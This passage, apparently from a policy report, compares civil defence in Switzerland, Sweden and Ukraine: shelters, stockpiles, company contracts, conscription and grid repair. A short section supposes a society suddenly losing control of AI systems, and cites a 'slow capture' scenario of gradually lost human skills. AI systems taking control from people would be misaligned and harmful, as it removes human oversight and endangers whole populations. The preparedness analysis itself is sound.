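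Residents would have to bring their own supplies to the shelter. Official advice is to keep a week's food and nine litres of water per person at home, which is enough water for three days at three litres a day. Bunk beds and dry toilets have been compulsory since 1987, though some older shelters still lack them. Only large shelters have kitchens, and the rules forbid gas and alcohol stoves because they use up oxygen, so a family in a small shelter would have to eat cold food.

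Much of the equipment is reaching the end of its life. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to modernise shelters amid global conflicts* reports that the government plans to modernise about 200 protective structures over 15 years. The online magazine Newly Swissed puts the cost at about 220 million francs. Swissinfo also reports that the cantons hold about 880 million francs in fees from developers who paid instead of building shelters, and that the authorities want to spend this money on public shelters more than 40 years old. The fee has therefore built up a repair fund without anyone having to argue for it in a yearly budget.

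The smallest shelters are harder to keep in use. An unpublished federal plan, revealed by the broadcaster SRF and described by Swissinfo, would have abolished private shelters with fewer than seven places. Their ventilation units are more than 40 years old and no longer made. Civil protection also doubted it could manage so many tiny shelters in an emergency. The Federal Office for Civil Protection now denies any plan to abolish them altogether and wants local authorities to decide case by case. These shelters hold about 700,000 places, less than a tenth of the total.

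### Stocks that belong to companies

Switzerland also requires some companies to hold stocks of essential goods. A company that imports or first sells more than a set quantity of these goods has to sign a storage contract with the Federal Office for National Economic Supply. The company owns the goods, keeps them in its own tanks or warehouses, and sells the oldest first as part of its normal trade. In recent years the targets have been about three to four months of normal consumption for staples such as grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil, around three months for many medicines, and four and a half months for petrol, diesel and heating oil.

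The state spends very little on these stocks. It guarantees the bank loans that companies use to finance the goods, so banks charge less interest. The companies pay a levy into funds run by each industry, which cover the storage costs. Customers ultimately pay through slightly higher prices. The arrangement attracts little attention, and when people do notice a stock, it is usually because officials want to remove it. In 2019, officials proposed ending the coffee stock, arguing that coffee has almost no calories and isn't vital to life. Importers and the public disagreed, and the stock remained in place.

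To release a stock, the authorities lower the quantity that companies must hold, and the companies sell the difference to their usual customers. The government did this with fuel in the summer of 2022, after low water on the Rhine and bottlenecks on the railways had slowed deliveries, and it did not need soldiers to distribute the fuel. The method suits a shortage in a working economy, where filling stations are open and customers can pay.

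The armed forces rely on the same economy. Federal auditors found the army's plan to spread its supplies over more sites broadly on track, but concluded that it underestimates how much the army depends on civilian infrastructure, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Army needs to be better prepared for war*. Internal projections put the programme's cost at up to 10 billion francs by 2040.

### What parliament didn't know

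These arrangements were once parts of a single plan. In 1973 the government published its concept of general defence (Gesamtverteidigung), the Swiss name for total defence. The concept combined the army, civil defence, economic supply, public information and foreign policy. At its height the army could call up more than 600,000 soldiers, in a country of fewer than seven million people. The concept also mentioned resistance in enemy-occupied territory, without explaining who would organise it.

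From about 1980, members of the general staff built up P-26, a secret stay-behind organisation whose members were supposed to remain in occupied territory and lead resistance there. It recruited a few hundred men and women with ordinary jobs, trained them in small cells and hid weapons, explosives and radios for them. Most members knew only a handful of the others.

Parliament found out about P-26 in 1990, when a commission of inquiry was examining the defence ministry after the discovery that federal police had kept files on hundreds of thousands of people. The commission concluded that P-26 lacked a proper legal basis and that elected politicians had no effective control over it, although a few members of parliament had known about it. The scenarios for activating it included an upheaval inside the country as well as a foreign occupation. It was unclear who would then decide whether a new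 Swiss government was legitimate. The government dissolved P-26 within days of the report.

P-26's defenders reply that an invader would have seized any list of members that parliament could read. That justifies keeping names and hiding places secret, but it doesn't explain why parliament couldn't vote on the purpose, the budget and the chain of command, and leave the names to a small supervisory body. P-26 would have done well on three of the four tests, because it could work without the state's ordinary systems, was spread over many cells, and practised. But its commanders answered to almost nobody, and its members had no good way to know whether an order to act was lawful.

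Secrecy also made P-26 fragile. It depended on the discretion of a few officials and ended less than a month after it became public. By then the shelter duty had been public law for almost thirty years, and thousands of owners and builders had invested in it. It outlived the Cold War.

### Concrete keeps better than skill

The shelters support the claim that legal duties leave behind a capacity that later governments find hard to remove. But this has been an easy test of the claim, because roughly the same four parties have shared the Swiss government since 1959 and no hostile successor has ever tried to abolish the system. Fear did subside in the quiet decades after 1990, and parliament loosened the shelter duty. Since a revision in 2011, only larger buildings have had to include a shelter. The existing rooms remained, because it costs money to demolish reinforced concrete and the rooms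 are useful as wine cellars.

The army lost its skills sooner. According to the Swiss Armed Forces' own history, a reform in 2004 made support for the civilian authorities the army's main task and kept national defence "merely as a competence". The Bundesrat now wants to stop selling old military sites and to bring disused command posts back into service, since that is easier than building new ones. It doesn't expect the army to be able to repel a full-scale attack before the late 2030s. Besides repairing the bunkers, the army must relearn how to fight from them, and most of the people who knew how have retired.

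Civil defence crews also did not always have the skill to begin with. In the 1970s Lucerne fitted out a motorway tunnel, the Sonnenberg, as a shelter for 20,000 people. When crews tried to convert it in a large exercise in 1987, they spent days carrying in beds and equipment, and one of the 350-tonne doors wouldn't close properly. The city later cut the shelter to a tenth of its size. Most Swiss shelters have never had such an exercise.

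Swiss soldiers get plenty of military training. They served 5.7 million days in 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Schweizer Armee leistete 5,7 Millionen Diensttage im Jahr 2025*. Only about 210,800 of those days, under 4%, went to operations and support, including 67,800 for the World Economic Forum in Davos. After a rockslide buried most of the village of Blatten in May 2025, the army provided 540 service days of help. The number is small partly because cantons and local services, which do most disaster work themselves, were able to cope, but it also means that few soldiers have ever helped to restore a town.

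Civil protection would have to do much of that work, and its members are also supposed to help people move into the shelters and live there. There are now six to seven shelters for each member. If recruitment doesn't improve, there will be more than seven by 2030. Many of those shelters will still have their original ventilators then.

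## What did Sweden lose when it let its civil defence lapse?

Finland took the idea of total defence partly from Sweden. After the Cold War, Sweden sold its stockpiles, ended its contracts with companies and stopped building shelters. Swedish governments have been trying to reverse this since 2015. Researchers and state auditors have studied both the dismantling and the rebuilding, so Sweden is the best-documented case of how fast a country can give up this capacity and how long it takes to get it back.

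### A society in reserve

Cold War total defence in Sweden had four branches: military, civil, economic and psychological. Civil defence ran shelters, evacuation and rescue. Economic defence had to keep the population supplied and the factories running if an enemy attacked or a nearby war cut off trade. Ingemarsdotter and Eriksson, in *Vi får klara oss själva* ("We have to manage on our own"), say these two branches built a whole society in reserve.

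The government set up an agency for economic defence in 1962, and during that decade the agency became a large wholesaler. It had about 800 depots holding a couple of thousand key goods, including chemicals for cleaning water, synthetic rubber, soap, dry batteries and spare parts. In 1969 these goods were worth more than a billion kronor, or almost nine billion in today's money. Separate stocks of food and oil were worth about another billion. The planners also kept old tablet-making machines in storage so that Sweden could resume making its own medicines. After the oil crisis of 1973–74, when the government rationed motor fuel for three weeks, the state blasted enormous oil stores out of rock.

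Companies had to do most of the production. A firm that mattered in a war or crisis could become a K-company (from *krigsviktig*, important in war). For a shoe factory, officials filled in a form with a contact person's name and telephone number, what the factory would make in wartime, and how much leather, electricity, oil and labour it would need. In normal times the factory sold shoes as usual. The number of K-companies rose from about 3,000 in 1962 to around 20,000 in 1978, according to Ingemarsdotter and Eriksson, and in the early 1970s some 50,000 people in business helped with the planning. Malmberg, Ottosson, Eriksson and colleagues (2023), in *The role of industry in Sweden's total defence*, write that in the 1950s and 1960s Sweden and Switzerland invested more in such economic preparations, relative to their wealth, than any other country.

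The number of people with wartime roles is less certain. *Försvarsutbildning för unga*, a report by Sweden's Christian Democratic party, puts the military's strength in the 1950s and 1960s at about 800,000 and claims that many times more people had civilian wartime posts. The second claim is hard to believe, because Sweden had only about seven and a half million inhabitants, including children. The shelters are easier to count because they still exist. There are about 65,000, with room for some seven million people.

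Parts of this system existed mainly on paper. Officials were supposed to visit each K-company at least every three years and update its form. *K-företagen och det ekonomiska försvaret under perioden 1962–2002* (Eriksson, Ottosson and Jansson, 2025) reports that it isn't hard to find forms in the archive that were filled in during the mid-1960s and apparently not touched again until a note in the 1990s declared them void. If war had come in 1980, many of the contact persons listed would have been out of date. Many K-companies had no current agreement or did not take part in the planning regularly. The agency repeatedly admitted that it cooperated well with whole industries but much less well with individual firms.

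### How it ended

The dismantling began before the Soviet Union fell. In its 1987 defence decision, the state gave up the stocks it kept for industry in case imports failed in peacetime, and left companies to rely on their own commercial stocks. It assumed that much trade would continue even in an international crisis. Gunnar Nordbeck, the head of the agency, protested that Sweden's dependence on other countries had not changed since 1982 in any way that justified the extra risk. The historian Wilhelm Agrell, whom Ingemarsdotter and Eriksson cite, attributes the decision to the cost of storage rather than a change in the threat.

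The economy had also changed. According to Malmberg and colleagues, by the mid-1980s Swedish factories either made too few textiles, shoes, fertilisers and batteries to supply the country in a crisis or made none at all. The state could have paid firms to keep producing these goods or bought much larger stocks, but it had other priorities. Fading fear of an enemy therefore explains only part of the decline, and a country that still feels threatened can lose its capacity because its factories close.

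While other parts of civil defence shrank, the state increased the number of food stores in the north from 40 to more than 70 between 1991 and 1994, because it worried about the long supply lines there. A few years later it emptied them. The stocks of farm supplies, such as fertiliser, were almost gone by 1997, and the food stocks a couple of years after that. The government's plan required the agency to sell all remaining emergency stocks by the end of 2002, except oil, which Sweden must hold under international agreements.

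The armed forces had even more to get rid of. In the spring of 2000 parliament decided to close many units. According to Riksdagens revisorer, parliament's auditors at the time, this was expected to make more than half of the military's supplies surplus, including large amounts of equipment for training and peacetime use. The armed forces aimed to dispose of most of it by the end of 2004. *Rebuilding Sweden's crisis preparedness* (Hägglund, 2020) describes how the state sold, donated or destroyed its goods, burning 7.3 million protective masks and cutting the number of field hospitals from around fifty to two. Hägglund dates the end of the emergency stocks to 2004, two years later than Ingemarsdotter and Eriksson do, perhaps because the military was still clearing out its depots.

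The legal duties and contracts also ended. About 11,000 companies still had K-contracts in the 1990s, but the authorities renegotiated or ended them, and in the four counties that Eriksson and colleagues studied, officials registered the last K-company in 1997 or 1998. Builders stopped having to provide shelters in 2002. In 2009 the state ended the monopoly of its pharmacy company, which had been responsible for supplying medicines throughout the country, and nobody took over that responsibility. The state stopped calling up conscripts in 2010.

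Along with the contracts, Sweden lost an up-to-date record of what each firm could make, and the habit of asking firms about it. Since 1978, business people had sat on councils for clothing, chemicals and metals, where they practised for the boards they would join in wartime. When those meetings stopped, civil servants lost the chance to get to know factory managers before a crisis.

### Why it seemed reasonable

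Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, when many Swedes hoped for a peaceful Russia and open borders. In 2001 the government declared the EU market Sweden's relevant supply area, meaning that Europe as a whole would produce what Sweden no longer did. Ulf Dinkenspiel, a former minister for Europe, called membership a gain for security but conceded that the EU had nothing to offer on supply preparedness. Young staff at the civil preparedness agency said they had heard when they started that "we've left that business with war behind".

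A better argument against the stocks was that they were becoming less useful. Nordbeck recalled that he had begun to doubt them soon after taking charge in 1979, because industry now depended on electronics and hospitals on disposable plastic goods, and a warehouse full of raw materials would no longer keep either of them going. He wanted to add other methods, such as Swedish substitutes for imports, and remembered an Uppsala newspaper that had managed to replace its imported ink. By 1998 the agency was promoting "brains instead of barns" abroad, meaning analysis, training and research in place of warehouses.

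Even so, politicians stressed in the 1996 defence decision that Sweden should be able to adapt and expand its defence if the world became more dangerous. That made it acceptable to give up stocks and people, provided Sweden noticed the danger in time and could rebuild quickly.

Sweden's reliance on trade failed its first serious test in the spring of 2020. Hägglund describes how France and Germany, close trading partners, stopped exporting goods needed to treat and prevent Covid-19 and kept them for their own people. Sweden's 21 regions each bought medical supplies in their own way, without coordination. Nordbeck had been right that old stocks were losing their value, but even a modest stock is more useful than a trade agreement when every country needs the same goods at once.

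### Seven slow years and then money

In April 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea, the Swedish government decided to resume planning for total defence. For the first three years it set aside no money for the civilian part. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Central government management of civil defence expansion* (2025) found that the government added just over 400 million kronor a year from 2018, and substantially more only from 2021. The work did not properly speed up until 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Sweden divided civil defence into sectors, such as food and energy, each with a responsible agency.

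In December 2024 parliament approved the defence decision for 2025–2030, which gives civil defence roughly 37 billion kronor over six years, compared with about 170 billion in additional money for the military. *Anslag 2:4 Krisberedskap Uppföljning 2025* (2026) reports that the civil defence agency (Myndigheten för civilt försvar, known as MSB until January 2026) distributed 2.22 billion kronor in 2025 to other agencies, municipalities, regions, voluntary organisations and researchers. That is over five times the yearly amount added in 2018, although the two sums don't cover exactly the same things.

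Everyone aged 16 to 70 who lives in Sweden has a legal duty to help in total defence, and this duty stayed in law while civil defence lapsed. In January 2024 the government began to use it again to conscript people for civilian jobs in municipal rescue services and electricity supply. It started with people who already had the training, such as former firefighters. That is much quicker than training newcomers, but it only works while there are enough former firefighters and electricians to call on.

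Swedish households received booklets about what to do in war from 1943 until the end of the Cold War. The 1952 edition told readers that not everyone could leave the cities, because society had to keep functioning. Every household received a new booklet in 2018 and another in late 2024. War on the Rocks notes that the 2018 booklet was timely, since Sweden's largest forest fires in modern times broke out a few months later, followed by a pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Printing a booklet is probably the easiest part of the system to restore, but it doesn't ensure that people make the preparations it recommends.

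**Shelters.** According to the agency's *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, a shelter must be ready for use within 48 hours, and people should be able to stay in it for at least three days with food they bring themselves. Nobody can be sure how many shelters meet these rules. An official named Brunnström told The Local that the agency had typically inspected only 1–2% of them a year over the past 15 years. Even at 2% a year, about 70% would have gone unchecked. In April 2025, SpaceWar reported that the agency had begun modernising shelters and was working on 25 of the 80 especially large ones. The agency expected the project to take two to three years and planned to replace the filters that keep out chemical and radioactive substances.

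**Grain.** The government planned to spend 575 million kronor on grain reserves in its 2026 budget, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Sweden securing emergency grain stocks*. In October 2025 the Board of Agriculture invited bids for the first stores, in the four northernmost counties, and expected the contractors to have grain in storage by spring 2026. The rest of the country is to follow by 2028. The state buys grain from companies that already trade in it and pays them to keep replacing old grain with new. Switzerland has a similar system, but its state does not own the stock.

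Sweden has plenty of grain, but most of it grows in the south. Farmers were expected to harvest almost 5.9 million tonnes in 2025, or more than 550 kilograms per inhabitant. The Board of Agriculture's *En robust livsmedelsförsörjning* notes that the far north has few farmers and that the grain trade owns no storage there, so the report's own model will not fully work in the places that need it most. In 1994, the state had dozens of food stockpiles in the north.

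In February 2026 the government also drafted a law on emergency food stocks, *Beredskapslager i livsmedelskedjan* (2026). It covers necessary food and, separately, food that is decisive for people's will to defend the country. The draft also allows for shortages caused by an extraordinary event other than war, which might include a long failure of digital systems. Parliament removed a similar kind of crisis from the plans in 1987.

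### Losing and restoring, side by side

The table shows how long each part of the system took to lose and how far Sweden has restored it. "No data" means none of the sources named above gives a figure.

| Part of the system | Time to lose it | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning across society | About 15 years, 1987–2002 | 11 years so far, the first seven slow |
| Food stocks | About 5 years, from the last expansion in 1994 | First northern grain due 11 years after planning resumed; other counties by 2028 |
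| Contracts with companies | About 5 years, from the last registrations in 1997–98 | New type of agreement proposed in 2025; no data on signings |
| Field hospitals | About 4 years, 2000–2004 | No data |
| Shelters | Building duty ended in 2002; no data on how fast the rooms decayed | 2–3 years for the 80 largest, from 2025; no data for the rest |
| Conscription | One decision, in 2010 | Military service resumed in 2018, civilian service in 2024; no data on civilian numbers |

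These times are rough, because capacity doesn't disappear on the day a law changes. Some of the K-contracts were worthless long before anyone cancelled them, while many shelters probably still work. But Sweden got rid of most of its goods in about five years and has replaced few of them in more than twice that time. Hägglund wrote in 2020 that the national system had vanished almost overnight and that rebuilding it would be slow and costly. She was right about the rebuilding, but the dismantling took years. Hardly anyone outside the agencies seems to have noticed it at the time.

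### What is still missing

The National Audit Office examined the years 2015 to 2024 in *Den statliga styrningen av det civila försvarets uppbyggnad* (Riksrevisionen, 2025). It concluded that the government had not managed the expansion of civil defence effectively enough and that total defence capability was still far too low. The government's goals were so general that agencies found it hard to know what to achieve. Many treated the requirement to consider total defence as too vague to act on, and did little or nothing about it. Funding often lasted only one year, so an agency could buy equipment but not safely hire the people to use it.

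Food was an exception. The government gave the food authorities clear tasks and money early on, and the auditors think it should have done the same in every sector. In many other sectors, agencies concentrated on their own offices until 2022 and began structured talks with companies only towards the end of the period. Swedish planners had put questions to businesses in the 1960s, though carelessly, and the country spent the ten years to 2025 preparing to ask them again.

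More recent reviews show that the problem persists. The Swedish Agency for Total Defence Analysis (MTFA), which evaluates the system, says in its report for 2025 that civil defence bodies still lack clear mandates. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *MTFA*, the agency considers the largest single obstacle to be the tension between county boards, which are responsible for areas, and central agencies, which are responsible for sectors. It also complains that other authorities failed to give it information it needed for its reviews. In an earlier evaluation, *Möjligheter och utmaningar med den nya strukturen* (2025), it noted that questions about who leads and who coordinates civil defence are not new. In May 2026 the government's adviser on cooperation with business, in *Kartläggning av POS inom försörjningsberedskapen för att stärka totalförsvaret i Sverige* (2026), described a Swedish model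 that was still emerging, with some parts yet to come.

### A system for another war

Some of what Sweden gave up was not worth restoring. The old planners prepared for invasion and blockade in a country that had its own shoe factories and a state telephone company. Malmberg and colleagues argue that Sweden couldn't simply reintroduce those planners' solutions after 2015. By then, foreign owners had bought many firms, the state had privatised others, EU rules restricted subsidies and public purchasing, and companies had cut their stocks to save money. A K-contract would guarantee very little if the firm's goods came by ship from Asia each week.

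Eriksson and colleagues add that the old system never worked as well as its defenders remember. It needed a long warning before a war, and in 1977 politicians also used it to save jobs in the struggling textile and clothing industry through subsidies that had little to do with defence. Eriksson and colleagues see more promise in the agreements that a government inquiry proposed in 2025. A company would agree to keep delivering its normal goods or services in abnormal conditions, and someone would regularly check that it could. Because such an agreement covers the company's everyday work, its staff are less likely to forget it.

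But a government inquiry into the protection of civilians, *Ett starkt skydd för civilbefolkningen vid höjd beredskap* (2022), concluded after the invasion of Ukraine that an armed attack on Sweden could harm civilians in much the same ways that planners feared in the Cold War. People would still need shelter, food and warmth. The critics are right about the methods, but their argument doesn't justify going fifteen years without any. Sweden could have given up the synthetic rubber and kept the register of firms up to date at very little cost.

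### Time, suppliers and people who remember

Sweden took seven years to get from deciding to rebuild its civil defence to doing serious work on it, even though conditions were good. Nobody attacked it, its banks and computers worked, and it could import what it no longer made. Most of its wartime laws were still in force, it had kept an organisation for peacetime accidents and disasters, and tens of thousands of concrete shelters remained under its houses. It could also study Finland's example.

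A society that suddenly lost control of AI systems might have none of these advantages, though this is an inference because no country has been through it. If many countries lost control at once, they would all be competing for the same generators and medicines, as they did for medical supplies in 2020, and the factories might have stopped. The 1996 decision assumed that a country can expand its preparations when danger appears, but that takes years of warning, and Sweden struggled to do it even with the warning it had from 2014.

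Gruetzemacher's slow capture, with its gradual loss of human skills, would resemble the Swedish experience more closely. The K-company forms went out of date and most shelters went uninspected without any official deciding that they should. The people responsible had other work, and nothing happened to show them the damage. An unused manual procedure in a hospital or a tax office could decay in the same way, and managers might keep counting it as a reserve for years.

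Knowledge is harder to replace than grain, and some of the people who have it will soon be too old to be required to help. A factory manager who was 40 when officials registered the last K-companies in 1998 is 68 today, and the legal duty to help in Sweden's total defence ends at 70.

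## What has Ukraine's war shown about civil preparedness?

Ukraine is the only one of the four countries to have used its system in a war, now for more than four and a half years. GMF's *When the Air Raid Sirens Start, It’s Too Late* (2026) observes that civil protection in the EU assumes limited crises, enough time to decide and infrastructure that keeps working, and that most of these assumptions failed when Russia invaded Ukraine. But Ukraine hadn't planned for such a war either. It improvised much of what other governments now want to copy, so they need to know which parts it had prepared beforehand.

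### Fifty-four days

Ukraine's parliament passed a law on national resistance in July 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2022, 54 days before Russia's full-scale invasion. The law drew on the systems of Lithuania, Estonia and Poland and passed with 313 votes, according to the Ukrainian think tank USCC. Parliament's summary of the bill, *Adopted as a basis the draft Law* (Verkhovna Rada, 2021), lists territorial defence units within the armed forces, volunteer formations attached to municipalities, and a resistance movement. Ukraine wrote the principle of resistance into public law and kept only the details secret, whereas Switzerland had hidden its resistance organisation from its parliament.

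Ukraine planned a territorial defence force of 10,000 career soldiers and 120,000 civilian reservists, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. They would form 25 brigades and 150 battalions, and recruitment was to continue until the end of June. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is building its territorial defense* (2022) reported that the force had 10,000 to 15,000 people after the first month, and that the state couldn't equip all the volunteers at once. Kyiv Post's sources said just over 600 reservists had signed up in Kyiv, a city of almost three million.

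Money was short as well. Three days before the invasion, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ruslan Khomchak* (2022) put the year's budget for forming the territorial defence at almost 3.1 billion hryvnias. That was about 24,000 hryvnias for each planned member, or some 840 dollars at the time, enough for little more than a uniform, a helmet and a radio.

### A queue of people with identity cards

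When the invasion began on 24 February 2022, the government dropped most of the procedure for joining the Territorial Defence Forces, and people needed only to show an identity card. About 50,000 had joined by the end of 26 February, according to Mykola Bielieskov's RUSI commentary *Ukraine’s Territorial Defence Forces*. Ukrainska Pravda's *100,000 people around Ukraine have joined Territorial defence units* (2022) put the number at 100,000 by 6 March. It reached only about 110,000 by May, so nearly everyone who joined that spring did so in the first ten days. About 70,000 more people joined some 700 volunteer formations.

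Although each region had to raise its own brigade, all the brigades came under the regular military's chain of command, as Coffee or Die Magazine reported before the war. Commanders were in place, at least on paper, but some officers didn't know how to plan an operation or organise training. The authorities in Kyiv handed out some 18,000 rifles to volunteers within about two days, but across the country the force lacked radios, body armour and vehicles, as well as the mortars, artillery and anti-tank missiles that it was supposed to have by law.

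The units were still useful. The first were in action within three or four hours. They formed the core of the resistance in Sumy, and together with a reconnaissance battalion they kept Russian troops out of the railway towns of Nizhyn and Pryluky. Units far from the front mainly kept order. From mid-April, when Russia began advancing slowly behind heavy artillery, lightly armed battalions did much worse, and some had to abandon their positions. By then, many were fighting far from the towns they had joined to defend.

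Bielieskov blames the weaknesses on lack of time and thinks the first weeks proved the model sound. The second claim is harder to accept, because thousands of Ukrainians also volunteered when Russia first attacked in 2014, without such a law, and many would probably have done so in 2022 anyway. The law probably made a modest but valuable contribution by giving the hundred thousand people who turned up in ten days a unit to join, a commander, and a right to pay and medical care.

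### What 2014 left behind

The older preparations had less to do with the law. By 2022, Russia's seizure of Crimea and the war in the Donbas had left Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of veterans and with charities that knew how to buy military equipment quickly. One of these charities, Come Back Alive, founded in 2014, helped supply basic gear that the territorial defence lacked. After 2015 the state turned the first territorial defence battalions into ordinary motorised units, so in 2022 it had to rebuild the force from a small core, although many experienced people remained.

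Ukraine had also reformed local government. Between 2015 and 2020 it merged about 11,000 small local councils into fewer than 1,500 municipalities and let them keep a large share of the income tax their residents paid. In 2014 a mayor had to ask the regional capital for money to mend a roof, but by 2022 a mayor could decide to buy a generator without asking. Many commentators count this reform among the main reasons the country held together. The Tony Blair Institute's *Five Lessons From Ukraine for Resilience Amid Instability* advises other governments to give local authorities the power and means to respond quickly within a national framework.

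The reform may well have helped, but it is difficult to measure how much. The first mergers were voluntary, so the councils that merged early were probably already better run or more ambitious. Every council had merged by the time of the invasion, so there are no unreformed municipalities for comparison. A researcher could compare early mergers with late ones, but would still have to separate the effect of the reform from the effects of distance to the front, local wealth and the number of people who had fled. The effect of volunteering is also difficult to measure. Volunteers may have helped their towns cope, or people may have volunteered more readily where towns were coping.

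The state had also moved many services online before the invasion. At an event held by the Finnish technology company Gofore, an adviser to the Ukrainian government said the country had relied on digital structures built long before 2022 (*Ukraine's lessons for Europe*, 2026). Both the adviser and Gofore had an interest in saying so, but the dates support the claim, since the government launched Diia, its app for official documents, in 2020.

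By coincidence, the grid company Ukrenergo disconnected Ukraine from the Russian and Belarusian electricity networks hours before the invasion, for a planned three-day test of running alone. Ukraine never reconnected to them, and ran its grid in isolation until it joined the continental European network on 16 March, much earlier than planned.

### Repairing the same substation again

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system more persistently than any other civilian service. The best account of how Ukrainians kept it running is the International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience* (early 2026). According to the report, before the war Ukraine had plenty of spare generating capacity left from Soviet times, but had planned only for single faults and short outages. Ukrainians first improvised many of the measures that the agency now recommends to other countries.

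Repair crews had to restore equipment faster than Russia could destroy it, and some sites have needed repair dozens of times. Companies that still employed their own engineers could start at once, while those that had outsourced maintenance depended on contractors. Companies also trained people for several jobs so that work could continue when a specialist was missing. Crews wait for permission from the army and the emergency service before they begin, because Russia often strikes the same place again soon after the first attack to hit the people repairing it.

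A large transformer can take a year or more to build, and Ukraine's came in many designs, so a spare from one substation often didn't fit another. Lithuania gave two 200-megavolt-ampere transformers that crews could install immediately because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltages. Many other donations needed extra engineering first. Ukraine has since set up a national transformer reserve, but the world's stock of Soviet-type equipment is shrinking as Russia destroys it.

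Ukraine began the war with very small oil reserves, no proper law on releasing them, and most of the oil in a few large terminals. Russia hit the terminals and refineries and closed the sea routes. Drivers queued for hours, and in the first weeks hospitals and waterworks risked running out of diesel for their generators. The government lifted its controls on fuel prices, which led private traders to bring in supplies by other routes. In 2023 it passed a law requiring suppliers to hold minimum reserves, much as Finland and Switzerland had done for decades.

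The war has damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's large, centralised generating capacity, compared with 7% of its distributed generation. Distributed generation means small units near the people they supply, such as rooftop solar panels, batteries and gas engines. A hospital in Zhytomyr can run intensive care and surgery for several hours on solar power and batteries. In the Vinnytsia region, five small grids can supply nearby settlements during a complete blackout.

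The 7% figure doesn't prove that small plants are seven or eight times safer, because Russia aimed at the big ones, where each hit did more harm. Russia might look harder for small plants if the country came to depend on them. There also have to be enough small plants. Olena Pavlenko, head of the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group, said in October 2026 that distributed generation would not cover Kyiv's needs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. Each plant with an internet connection also gives hackers another way in, which the IEA lists as a drawback of the approach.

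More than 30% of Ukrainian households depend on district heating, in which a central plant pipes hot water to whole neighbourhoods. When a plant fails, people plug in electric heaters and overload a grid that is already short of power. Kharkiv, close to the front, prepared for the winter of 2025–26 with heat pumps, mobile boiler houses and small plants that produce both heat and electricity. The IEA judges that it was better prepared in January 2026 than Kyiv, where more than 5,500 apartment buildings lost heating. But Rzeczpospolita's *Ukraińska energetyka po najtrudniejszej zimie od wybuchu wojny. Jakie wnioski?* lists Kharkiv among the large cities whose power systems Russia brought down that winter by concentrating missiles and drones on one place at a time.

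From November 2022 the authorities also opened thousands of "points of invincibility" for people to use during power cuts. These were heated rooms and tents with generators, where anyone could get warm, drink tea and charge a phone. Cafés did the same without waiting for instructions. Where phones failed, officials reached people with sirens, battery radios and notices on walls, and local staff knocked on doors.

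Ukraine's railways already had some of the most useful practices in place before the war, such as keeping their own repair crews, their own communications and diesel engines that could replace electric ones. In the first months of the war, they carried around four million people away from the fighting, while managers directed traffic from moving trains to make themselves harder to find.

### Counting attacks and megawatts

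Counts of attacks on Ukraine's energy system use different measures. The energy ministry counted about 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. 24 часа's *Енергийният министър на Украйна* quotes the minister as giving 612 "combined attacks" that year, probably because one night's wave can count as a single combined attack or as dozens of hits. UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* reports a third count, from the research group Green Deal Ukraina, of 5,796 strikes on the grid by February 2026.

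The amount of working power is a better guide to what people went through. The table's August figure comes from ABC Color's *Ucrania prepara su sistema energético para un invierno difícil* (2026) and is the only one that includes imports.

| Date | Power available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 GW | Rzeczpospolita |
| Mid-2024 | 12 GW | Rzeczpospolita |
| Before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 GW | Rzeczpospolita |
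| Mid-January 2026 | About 11 GW, for a demand of 18 GW | IEA |
| August 2026 | 15 GW, with imports | ABC Color |

Ukrainians rebuilt more than 5 GW of power capacity in little over a year, then lost more than 6 GW in a single winter. In 2025 the average household spent 1,951 hours without electricity, about 22% of the year. In January 2026 parts of Kyiv had no power for at least 17 hours a day. A United Nations report summarised in Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* found that damage to heating systems left hundreds of thousands of people without heat and hot water for weeks, at temperatures below minus 20°C.

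By August, crews had repaired 4.8 GW of the capacity damaged that winter and expected to restore another 4 GW by the end of the year. Russia then shifted its attacks again, from power stations to substations and high-voltage lines. On 7 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it consumed but couldn't transmit it to Kyiv and several other regions. By late November some regions were without power for up to 16 hours a day, as LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026) reported, citing Ukrenergo.

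The most recent figures are the hardest to interpret. The Insider's *За неделю с 23 по 29 ноября в регионах Украины зафиксировано* (2026) counted at least 199 power cuts in 20 regions in the last full week of November, down from 220 the week before. The article suggests that part of the fall may reflect a new rule restricting what the media can report about the damage, though the rule took effect only on 28 November, near the end of that week. According to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record*, the power company DTEK said it restored electricity to nearly eight million households in November, its highest figure of the war. Almost four million of these were in the Odesa region, which had only about 2.4 million inhabitants before the invasion. DTEK must have counted the same homes several times, so the high total also reflects a record number of power cuts.

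DiXi Group expects Ukraine to run short of power this winter even if the weather is mild and power stations suffer no major new damage. In that case, shortages would total about 290 hours between November and March. With heavier attacks, they would total about 2,460 hours, or 68% of the time, according to UA.News' *Zimą Ukraina stanie w obliczu niedoboru energii elektrycznej niezależnie od scenariusza*.

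### What the Finns took home

Finland's supply agency has followed the war from the start and taken officials and company managers to Ukraine to study it. On 27 October 2026 it published its conclusions, Huoltovarmuuskeskus' *Ukrainan opit Suomen huoltovarmuudelle* (2026) ("Ukraine's lessons for Finland's security of supply"). The agency stresses six:

- **Available staff.** A society can't function without people fit to run it.
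- **Dispersed functions.** Destroying a small unit disrupts less than destroying a large one.
- **Managed dependence on energy, telecoms and logistics.** Everything else needs all three.
- **Fast repair.** Daily life can resume only when someone has mended the damage.
- **A shared picture of events.** Phone apps, for example, tell people when to take shelter.
- **Public-private cooperation.** Companies provide many of the services that people depend on.

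The agency's more general finding is that a society's ability to function in a long crisis depends not only on stocks, backup systems and the protection of individual functions, but also on people being able to adapt, repair and keep working for years. This is notable because the agency is best known for storing grain. Finland's grain target covers six months, and the war in Ukraine has lasted more than nine times as long. No country could store enough grain for a war of that length, but farmers, millers and lorry drivers can feed a country indefinitely if they keep working.

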